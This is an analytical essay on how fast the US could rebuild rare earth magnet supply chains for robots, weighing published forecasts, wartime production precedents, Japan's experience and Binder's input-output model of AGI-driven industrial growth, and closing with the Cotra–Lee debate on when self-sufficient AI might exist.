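Jackson and Parodi, in *US set to narrow its rare earth gap, others not so much*, calculated from IEA data that the United States was on course to meet about 95% of its own demand for neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium in 2030. The calculation assumes that companies complete every planned project on time.

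The combined total doesn't show whether a country produces any heavy rare earths. World supply in 2024 included 87,000 tonnes of NdPr and at most 4,700 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium, so NdPr made up about 95% of the weight. A country with the same mix of demand could therefore supply about 95% of its needs by weight without producing any dysprosium or terbium. Jackson and Parodi report that the West as a whole will still depend on China for 91% of its heavy rare earths in 2030.

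More recent figures are also less favourable for light rare earths. Gulf Times reports estimates from the consultancy Benchmark Mineral Intelligence that the United States could meet 42% of its demand for the two most widely used rare earths in September 2026. In five years, it would still import nearly a quarter of what it needs.

The 42% is plausible. If it represents Mountain Pass's output of about 4,000 tonnes of NdPr oxide a year, total US demand is about 9,500 tonnes. At 1.84 tonnes of magnets per tonne of oxide, that would make about 17,500 tonnes of magnets, very close to Lifton's estimate. A million robots a year would increase US demand by almost a fifth. Other uses are growing too. *New rare earth supply falls short of rising global demand* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence expects world demand for key rare earths to rise by about 7% a year through 2030. If US demand grew that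 fast and output stayed the same, the share of demand met would fall from 42% to 32% by 2030.

The assumption that every project succeeds also matters. BCG gave an 80% chance of success to projects it considered probable and 30% to the least likely ones. If a chain needs a mine, a refinery, a metal plant and a magnet plant, each with an independent 80% chance, the chance that all four succeed is 41%. The real chance may be somewhat higher, because high prices or government support would help all four.

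### A decade: the wait for heavy rare earths

In May 2026, Bloomberg estimated from three consultancies' projections that Western countries could loosen China's hold on light rare earths by about 2030, but that heavy ones would take until the mid-2030s, according to JBizNews. JBizNews's account isn't fully up to date, because it describes Lynas's Texas plant as going ahead, although Lynas had agreed in March to supply the US government from its existing plants. Bloomberg's estimate agrees well with the schedule for a new domestic mine, which ends in late 2035.

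McKinsey expects producers outside China to meet less than 20% of world demand for dysprosium and terbium by 2035, according to *America's manufacturing Achilles' heel* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But 20% of the 2024 supply would be 940 tonnes, enough for more than 15 million robots. Makers of cars and other products would compete for this material, so the forecast of a general shortage doesn't show how much robot makers could buy.

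Robot makers could afford to pay much more for dysprosium. The 60 grams a factory needs for one robot cost about $16 as oxide at the 2025 price, so a tenfold rise would add only about $150 per robot. Carmakers could afford such prices too, but makers of cheaper products might switch to other magnets, which would free some dysprosium.

### 10 to 15 years: refining under American rules

Econofact estimates that rebuilding the American supply chain for light and heavy rare earths would take another 10 to 15 years for refining and processing, and 15 to 20 years for the whole chain. It attributes the delay to waste, capital costs and permits. Building the stages in sequence would take 19 years, which falls within the longer range, but Econofact doesn't show how it arrived at that range.

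Some of Econofact's inputs make its estimate too pessimistic. It uses the 29-year average for a new American mine, which depends mostly on projects that have not opened. It also gives seven to ten years for licensing refineries, while Gulf News gives the same range for mining permits, so one of them may have applied the figure to the wrong stage. Econofact's account of existing capacity mentions a metal plant in Texas but not the separation plant at Mountain Pass, which was already producing NdPr oxide in 2024.

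The paper also predates several large government deals. Its example of federal support is $450 million under the Defense Production Act, while CSIS counted more than $7.3 billion in commitments by spring 2026. More money can let companies build in parallel, but training experienced operators and finding a suitable mineral deposit still take time.

| Estimate | Expected date | Elements | Volume | Countries | Cost assumption |
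|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP Materials, 3 years | December 2028 | Those in NdFeB magnets | "Significant", no tonnage | United States, with allied help | Continued government support |
| Jackson and Parodi, 95% | 2030 | Nd, Pr, Dy and Tb combined | 95% of US demand | United States | All planned projects get funding |
| Bloomberg, a decade | About 2030 for light, mid-2030s for heavy | Light and heavy separately | End of dependence on China | United States and other Western countries | No total in JBizNews's account |
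| Econofact, 10 to 15 years | 2035 to 2040 | Light and heavy | Complete refining and processing | United States | High costs, no total |

The IEA estimates that supplying all the magnet rare earths needed outside China would cost about $60 billion over the next decade, with almost half going to refining and about a third to magnet production. Current plans fall furthest short at the end of the chain. By 2035, existing and announced mines outside China could supply more than 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year and refineries almost 40,000 tonnes, but announced metal, alloy and magnet projects add up to only about 18,000 tonnes.

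Defence needs are much smaller than commercial ones, so officials can report success while other buyers still depend on China. CSIS expects projects with US purchasing agreements to cover a considerable part of defence demand by the end of the decade, but is unsure whether they can also supply commercial industry, especially with heavy rare earths.

### Synthetic rubber in the Second World War

Governments have rebuilt supply chains faster than most of these estimates suggest. In early 1942, Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber. To make synthetic rubber instead, the country needed new plants to produce the two main ingredients, butadiene and styrene, and to combine them. Denain and Rivière find that building the industry from almost nothing took four years, even with massive government funding.

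The US government paid for most of the plants, and chemical, oil and rubber companies ran them. The companies shared patents and made a standard type of rubber, so they could learn from one another. They also made some butadiene from grain alcohol, at a higher cost, while they were still building plants that used petroleum. A robot industry could copy this approach by buying expensive dysprosium from allied countries until a domestic mine opens.

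The wartime rubber case resembles the rare earth problem because a rival had cut off an essential material, and the replacement took several chemical stages to make. But the United States already had plenty of oil and grain, and its own firms could make the pumps, tanks and distillation columns. The chemistry was known, since German companies had developed a similar rubber before the war. Tyre makers needed all the rubber they could get, and no foreign producer could undercut the new plants. Four years is therefore a reasonable benchmark for a chain based on existing mines, but not for one that needs a new mine or its own machine makers.

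### Wartime planes, tanks, shells and drones

Denain and Rivière compare how fast production grew before and during several wars. A multiplier of 2 means that output doubled each year. The last column shows how many years American magnet production would need at each wartime rate, assuming it has to grow 17-fold, from 1,000 to 17,000 tonnes a year. This is ln(17) divided by ln(multiplier).

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier during | Years to grow 17-fold |
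|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.9 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 4.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 1.8 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 10.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 5.3 |

The answers run from under two years to more than ten, so past growth rates alone are a weak guide. Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks multiply growth by about 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases, a range that excludes synthetic rubber and drones. The highest rates also partly reflect a low starting point, since quadrupling output is much easier when a country has only one small plant.

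Planes and tanks are more like robots than rubber is, because they contain motors, gears, bearings and thousands of other parts. The United States made them quickly during World War II by converting car factories, and the same approach could work for robot assembly. But the country then had a large machine-tool industry and its own steel, and the government could order companies to stop making cars. American robot makers today would have to import many machines and compete with carmakers for magnets.

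Artillery shell production is a useful peacetime comparison, since neither the United States nor the European Union was itself at war. Governments wanted far more shells and already had designs and factories, yet output grew by only 70% a year. Magnets are harder to make, and the companies that buy them for robots have less certain plans than an army.

Production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, began in small workshops and rose to more than 2 million a year. The workshops relied heavily on motors and electronics from China. Their growth shows how quickly a country can assemble machines when it can buy the parts, but it provides little evidence about how quickly the country could replace those parts.

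### Japan after 2010

Japan is the closest precedent because it tried to reduce its use of Chinese rare earths in peacetime, while facing the same low-cost competitors. It already had experienced magnet makers, which the United States mostly lacks. CSIS reports that since 2011 Japan has invested in rare earth projects in countries including Namibia and France, put $250 million into Lynas, and paid for research into recycling, new magnets and seabed mining.

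After 15 years, China still supplies about 76% of Japan's rare earth imports, according to JBizNews. That share understates Japan's progress, because Japan also uses less rare earth material than it did. If China supplied about 90% of Japan's rare earths in 2010 and demand has since fallen by 30%, as the IEA estimates, the amount from China has fallen by around 40%. The real reduction may be smaller, because Japan may now import some of those rare earths inside finished Chinese magnets.

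A growing robot industry can't expect its total demand to fall in the same way, because a tenfold increase in production would outweigh even a 30% reduction in the material used per robot. However, the United States has a large domestic mine, which Japan lacked, and is spending much more than Japan did.

Heavy rare earths took Japan the longest to source outside China. JBizNews reports that until recently almost all of Japan's supply of them came from China. Lynas produced its first commercial dysprosium oxide in May 2025, about 14 years after Japan began its investments. Low prices probably gave the company little reason to separate heavy rare earths sooner, so the technical work alone need not take that long. But the wait was longer than the nine-year schedule for a new American mine, even though Lynas's mine and refinery were operating for most of that time.

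## How fast industry could grow once robots do the work

In all the schedules so far, people build and run the plants. If AI and robots could do all industrial labour, a shortage of furnace operators or engineers would matter much less, because factories could build more robots to do those jobs. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that physical output could then double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now. But an economy would first need several years to shift its output towards machinery, metals and construction, and a small industry such as magnet-making could delay the faster growth for longer.

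To estimate how fast industry could grow, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. The estimate includes no other new technology, so factories use the same methods as today, with robots and computers in place of people.

### What input-output tables record

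An input-output table shows what each industry buys from every other industry. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show its purchases of ore and electricity and its sales to aircraft makers. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percent. The US government bases its detailed tables on a survey of businesses it runs every five years, and the latest tables cover 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

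*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first in Binder's series of technical articles, combines these data into three matrices. Matrix A gives the materials and services an industry uses up for each dollar of output. B gives the equipment and buildings it needs for each dollar of yearly output, and D gives the yearly cost of replacing those that wear out. If x is the list of all industries' outputs and people consume nothing, then:

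x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt)

Output is used up in production, replaces worn-out capital or becomes new capital. The equation is a version of Leontief's dynamic model, which assumes that making one unit of a product always takes the same amount of materials (*Dynamic intersectoral models with power-law memory*, 2017).

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth such an economy can sustain. Every industry has to grow at the same rate, g, because any industry that fell behind would soon leave the others short of its product. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) defines the maximum as the largest growth factor at which the output of every good keeps up with its use as an input. Replacing x with v multiplied by e^(gt), where v is the relative size of each industry, gives:

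(I − A − D)v = gBv

The left side is the output that remains after materials and replacements (I is the identity matrix), and the right side is the new capital needed for growth. If all the industries in an economy depend on one another, they can all have positive output at only one value of g.

### An economy with two industries

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one industry makes machines, including robots, and the other makes materials, including energy. Each dollar of machine output uses 40 cents of materials, and each dollar of materials output uses 20 cents of materials. Producing a dollar of output per year requires $1 of machines in the machine industry and $2 in the materials industry. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

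| | Machine industry | Materials industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | $100 | $50 |
| Materials used | $40 | $10 |
| Machines in place | $100 | $100 |
| Machines worn out each year | $10 | $10 |

The two industries use all $50 of the materials produced. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 replace old ones and $80 add to the stock of $200. The stock therefore grows at a rate of 80/200, or 0.4 a year, and doubles in ln(2)/0.4, or 1.7 years.

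If the machines ran twice as many hours and still lasted as many years, the same $200 stock could produce $200 of machines a year. After replacements, $180 would be left for growth. The growth rate would rise to 0.9 a year, and output would double in about nine months.

If new machines took a year to install, the industries would have to build today for next year's larger output. That multiplies the capital needed for growth by e^g, where g is the annual growth rate, so g × e^g = 0.4 and g falls to about 0.3. The doubling time rises from 1.7 to 2.3 years, an increase of about 0.6 years, which is less than the one-year delay.

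### Results for 398 American industries

Binder solves the same equation for 398 industries, plus one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. The result depends heavily on how intensively factories use their equipment.

| Use of equipment | Growth rate if labour were free | Growth rate with robots and computers | Doubling time | Doubling time if robots and computing cost 10 times as much |
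|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 a year | 0.56 a year | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 a year | 0.72 a year | 1 year | 1.7 years |
| Emergency (round the clock, with stops for maintenance) | 0.85 a year | 0.79 a year | 10½ months | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 a year | 1.26 a year | 6½ months | 1 year |

These rates are continuously compounded, so at 0.56 a year output grows by 75% in a year, and at 0.79 it more than doubles. Binder thinks an automated economy would fall between the last two rows, because robots can work at night but tools wear out and equipment has to cool.

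The price of robots has a small effect on growth because robots are cheap compared with the labour they replace. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, who would together earn $280,000 a year. The parts alone for a humanoid without Chinese components cost about $131,000, which is between the robot costs in Binder's main case and in the case with tenfold costs. Buying American parts would therefore slow growth somewhat but not prevent it.

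The growth rates are similar for other industrial countries. In a simpler version of the model, with free labour and 45 industries, the doubling time is 1.3 years for the United States, 1.4 for Japan and 1.8 for Germany. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude from growth theory that automating production would greatly increase growth, even without automated research.

Construction delays and consumption lower the rates in the table. The growth rate at emergency use falls to 0.59 a year, a doubling time of 1.2 years, if delays average six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and mining and energy are twice as capital-intensive. Binder also estimates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would double every 20 months.

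Industry could grow faster if production were designed for robots. Factories would need no offices or changing rooms, vehicles would need no driver's cabs, and manufacturers could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a continuous growth rate of 100% to 200% a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Some of the adjustments behind this estimate are rough guesses, including how much lighter each kind of equipment could be.

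### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

An economy can't grow at these rates until it has enough industries that make capital goods. In the two-industry example, suppose the $200 of machines mostly made consumer goods and the economy built only $20 of machines a year. All $20 would go to replacing worn-out machines, and the stock would not grow. Investors would first have to direct new machines to factories that make machines.

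The real US economy also has a different mix of output from the one that would grow fastest. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to 17.1%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Most services and consumer goods would shrink to a tiny share.

Binder models the shift to robot labor with a simplified table of 71 industries, assuming that a planner chooses the investments and that people's consumption never falls below today's level. Energy output is the best single measure of progress, because every industry needs energy and power plants take a lot of capital. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months, but energy output takes years to double.

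Without construction delays, energy output first doubles after 4.3 years at current equipment use and 2.4 years at emergency use. The next table keeps equipment at emergency use, adds these delays and limits the share of output that the country saves.

| Output saved | Construction delay | First doubling of energy output | Additional time for second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
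| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | More than 3 years |

The second doubling is faster because by then the economy has many more machine and metal factories. Saving more than about 70% of output does little to speed up growth, since the capital-goods industries can't expand any faster.

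Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would save at most a few months. Most existing buildings and machines still produce things people need, and most of the surplus is property such as housing, which is of little use in a factory.

Without construction delays, and at emergency use, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder finds the early part of this path broadly comparable with Denain and Rivière's estimates for 2030, and takes their plausible range to be 5 to 15 million robots a year.

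### Why poorer ores slow growth only slightly

A larger economy has to mine poorer ore, and each tonne of metal then takes more trucks, mills and energy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that if the economy doubled, copper mines would work ore with 0.37% copper, compared with about 0.5% today, and would need 40% more capital per tonne of copper. If the economy grew tenfold, the ore would contain 0.15% copper and capital per tonne would rise more than threefold. With the same tenfold growth, capital per tonne of dysprosium would rise sevenfold, because companies would have to mine and process large amounts of other, unwanted rare earths to get it.

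For metals and minerals overall, the likely increases over the first several doublings lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, which adds about eight days to the doubling time at emergency use. Even if mines for iron, gold, silver and various other ores needed ten times as much capital, the doubling time would rise by only about a month, because mining is a small part of the economy.

Oil is a bigger problem. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels and has about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels left. Doubling the economy's buildings and equipment with today's methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and a fivefold increase would take more than what is left. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power and batteries, at the costs expected for 2030, would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, a doubling time of a year and a half. With nuclear power, the rate would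 be 0.50.

### A separate estimate of robot doubling

Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar result with much simpler arithmetic in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold through better workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs. Next, robots take over the physical work and build more robots. Eventually, very small machines build almost anything.

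Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial speed of the robot stage in two ways. One compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. US manufacturing adds $2.60 a year for every $5.40 of capital, so it takes about two years to add as much value as its capital is worth. They think better management by AI could reduce this to a year or less.

The other method is to calculate how long a robot takes to earn back its price. A robot that works day and night at twice the average speed could do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would earn that back in five months. But robot makers would also need new factories, and building them quickly is expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to one or two years. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost today.

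This agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory comparison, and both studies rely on American data about the value of capital. Forethought's overall conclusion is more cautious than its two calculations. It concludes that the first doublings would probably take "a few years, rather than months or decades". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

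Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled.

### What large industry groups hide

Binder's model is better evidence about a whole economy than about a domestic supply chain for magnets or gears. The model's robot industry buys a mix of machinery, electronics, car parts and electrical equipment, and uses the same kind of factory as a carmaker. Magnets are not a separate input. Rare earth refining is too small to be its own industry even in the 398-industry version. The 71-industry version includes it in chemicals and puts chip-making tools in machinery.

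Suppose a chemical industry with $100 of output includes $1 of rare earth refining. If the other $99 doubles and refining stays the same, the industry's output in the model almost doubles, to $199, but magnet makers have no more rare earths than before. The result for poorer ores has the same limitation. It allows for higher material prices, but not for a sudden shortage like the one that halted production at some carmakers in 2025.

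The model's treatment of trade is another limitation. The steady growth rates are for a closed economy that already has every industry it needs. For the transition, Binder assumes that existing trade continues and domestic plants supply everything beyond it. The model therefore doesn't include the United States losing access to Chinese magnets or building a kind of plant it has never operated.

If the fleet grew from 20 million robots to 300 million between the fourth and eighth years, building the additional 280 million would take about 910,000 tonnes of magnets. That is 228,000 tonnes a year, or about three-quarters of current world output. The robots would also need about 4,000 tonnes of dysprosium a year, equal to 85% of the 2024 world supply of heavy rare earths. If American plants made 1,000 tonnes of magnets in 2028, their output would have to double almost eight times to reach 228,000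 tonnes.

Robot makers could reduce these amounts. Many machines in an automated factory would be fixed arms or vehicles, which can more easily use heavy motors with ferrite magnets or no magnets. But that would require new motor designs, and Binder's calculation assumes that production methods stay the same.

The transition model also applies one construction delay to every industry. Binder later gave each industry its own delay and got a steady growth rate of 0.68 a year, slightly above the 0.63 from a comparable calculation with two delays. But that result applies after the transition and assumes that AI removes all time spent on permits and paperwork. In the first few years, one slow stage could hold back the rest, as a magnet plant does in the schedule based on existing mines.

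Robots would shorten some delays in the magnet supply chain more than others. They could work on a building site all night and wind transformer coils that people now wind by hand. But a row of separation tanks would still take almost as long to settle, and a customer who wants a thousand-hour motor test would still wait about six weeks.

### Whether chips would hold back growth

Readers of Binder's articles have objected that the most advanced chips would be the main obstacle, because chip plants are complex and slow to build. Binder replies that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs. In the fastest-growing economy, data centres account for 0.5% of output and robot manufacturing for 1.4%. Companies can also respond to long construction times by starting more plants earlier. Binder acknowledges not having studied the question in detail and says a shortage might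 not show up in the larger industry groups.

The reply is more convincing once an economy has been growing for some time than in the first years of growth. More spending can't quickly create a second supplier of lithography machines like ASML's, and TSMC's first Arizona plant took about three and a half years to build and start up.

The number of chips needed is also very uncertain. Binder assumes that a $425,000 server and its share of a data centre can replace about 130 workers, or roughly $3,300 of equipment per worker. This depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. If Binder's figure is in the middle of that range, the highest estimate would mean $330,000 per worker, ten times the figure in Binder's expensive case. Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher would slow growth considerably, but expects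 those costs to fall quickly.

### Slow mines and fast doubling

The economy can double more often than every three years even if a mine takes three years to build. If demand doubles every year, companies have to start mines three years early and make them large enough for eight times today's demand. This is expensive but possible when mining is only about 1% of output. If the delay has the same effect as an eightfold increase in the capital cost of mines for iron and other ores, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to between 0.71 and 0.75 a year.

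That argument works only if companies already know where to dig. Mines have taken an average of 15.7 years to go from discovery to production. If demand doubled every year, a company that began exploring today would have to plan for demand over 50,000 times as high as it is now. AI might find and study deposits much faster, but drilling and pilot tests would still take time. Almost all the ore for the first few years of growth would have to come from existing mines and already explored deposits.

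### Learning what experienced workers know

Another objection is that much industrial skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Binder answers that remote office work also involves tacit knowledge, so any AI that could do all remote office work would have to be good at acquiring such knowledge. Once one system had learned a skill, a company could copy it as often as needed.

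Copying a trained AI system would remove the training problem described earlier, in which two separation teams took nine years to grow to sixteen. But the first system would still have to learn at a working plant. Chinese plants would probably be closed to an American company, so it would have to train the AI at Mountain Pass or, with Lynas's agreement, in Malaysia. Learning by trial and error would be slow however fast the AI was, because the chemistry takes time and a mistake in the tanks can affect the product for weeks.

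Binder argues that growth would not stop if robots could not do a few tasks, because people freed from other work could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, which would take a little over four years if output doubled every year. The calculation holds only if those workers have the right skills and are in the right places, which is a reasonable assumption for plugging in cables but a poor one for running a separation plant.

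Binder also expects regulation to delay growth more than prevent it, since a state or country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them. Vasco Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. An input-output table can show what output an economy could reinvest, but not whether investors will trust that there will be enough demand or whether voters will accept the mines it would need.

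### AI that needs no human labour

The most extreme case is a system of AI, robots, mines and factories that could keep expanding even if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, calls this self-sufficient AI. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, disagree widely about when it might exist. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not exist within 10 years, while Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

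Much of their disagreement is about robot bodies. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are of little use mainly because their software is poor. If so, better AI could make the existing designs useful, and production is already growing. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have a fine sense of touch and heal when cut. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week, he argues, is not worth buying. He also points to sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier but still are not everywhere.

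Under Binder's cost assumptions, frequent repairs alone might not make robots uneconomic. If a $30,000 robot needed a $3,000 repair every week, the repairs would cost $156,000 a year, compared with $280,000 for the four workers it replaced. The margin would shrink if the robot spent much of its time in the workshop. A self-sufficient system would also need robots that could do the repairs, and Binder considers maintenance done by touch in cramped places one of the hardest jobs to automate.

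Lee expects the step from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots to take 10 to 20 years. Yearly doubling would fit that timeline, since manufacturers that built 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled production every year would have built 100 million by about 2036 and a billion by about 2039. Lee and Cotra therefore disagree less about how fast production could grow than about whether today's robots are good enough to count as working prototypes.

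Lee and Cotra also disagree about the last few percent of the work. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or unloading a self-driving truck. These tasks are spread around the world, so a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn most of the remaining tasks together, much as language models learned to write essays and code around the same time. She also thinks highly intelligent AI might develop small, partly biological machines that replicate themselves, which would make humanoids unnecessary.

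Lee uses chip plants as an example of tacit knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on what those workers know, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by experiment. That incentive is weaker in a small industry such as rare earth separation, where a company would save only a few hundred salaries.

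Lee and Cotra would both watch how many humanoids companies build and how well the robots' hands work, and Lee would focus particularly on cost and repairs. Cotra would also like someone to count how many people the AI industry needs, including those in mines and power plants. She guesses the number today is in the tens of millions.

Lee thinks AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. This arrangement resembles Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, and it could help a country rebuild its magnet industry well before robots run the plants. A few experienced separation engineers, with AI that had learned from them, could supervise new operators at several refineries at once.
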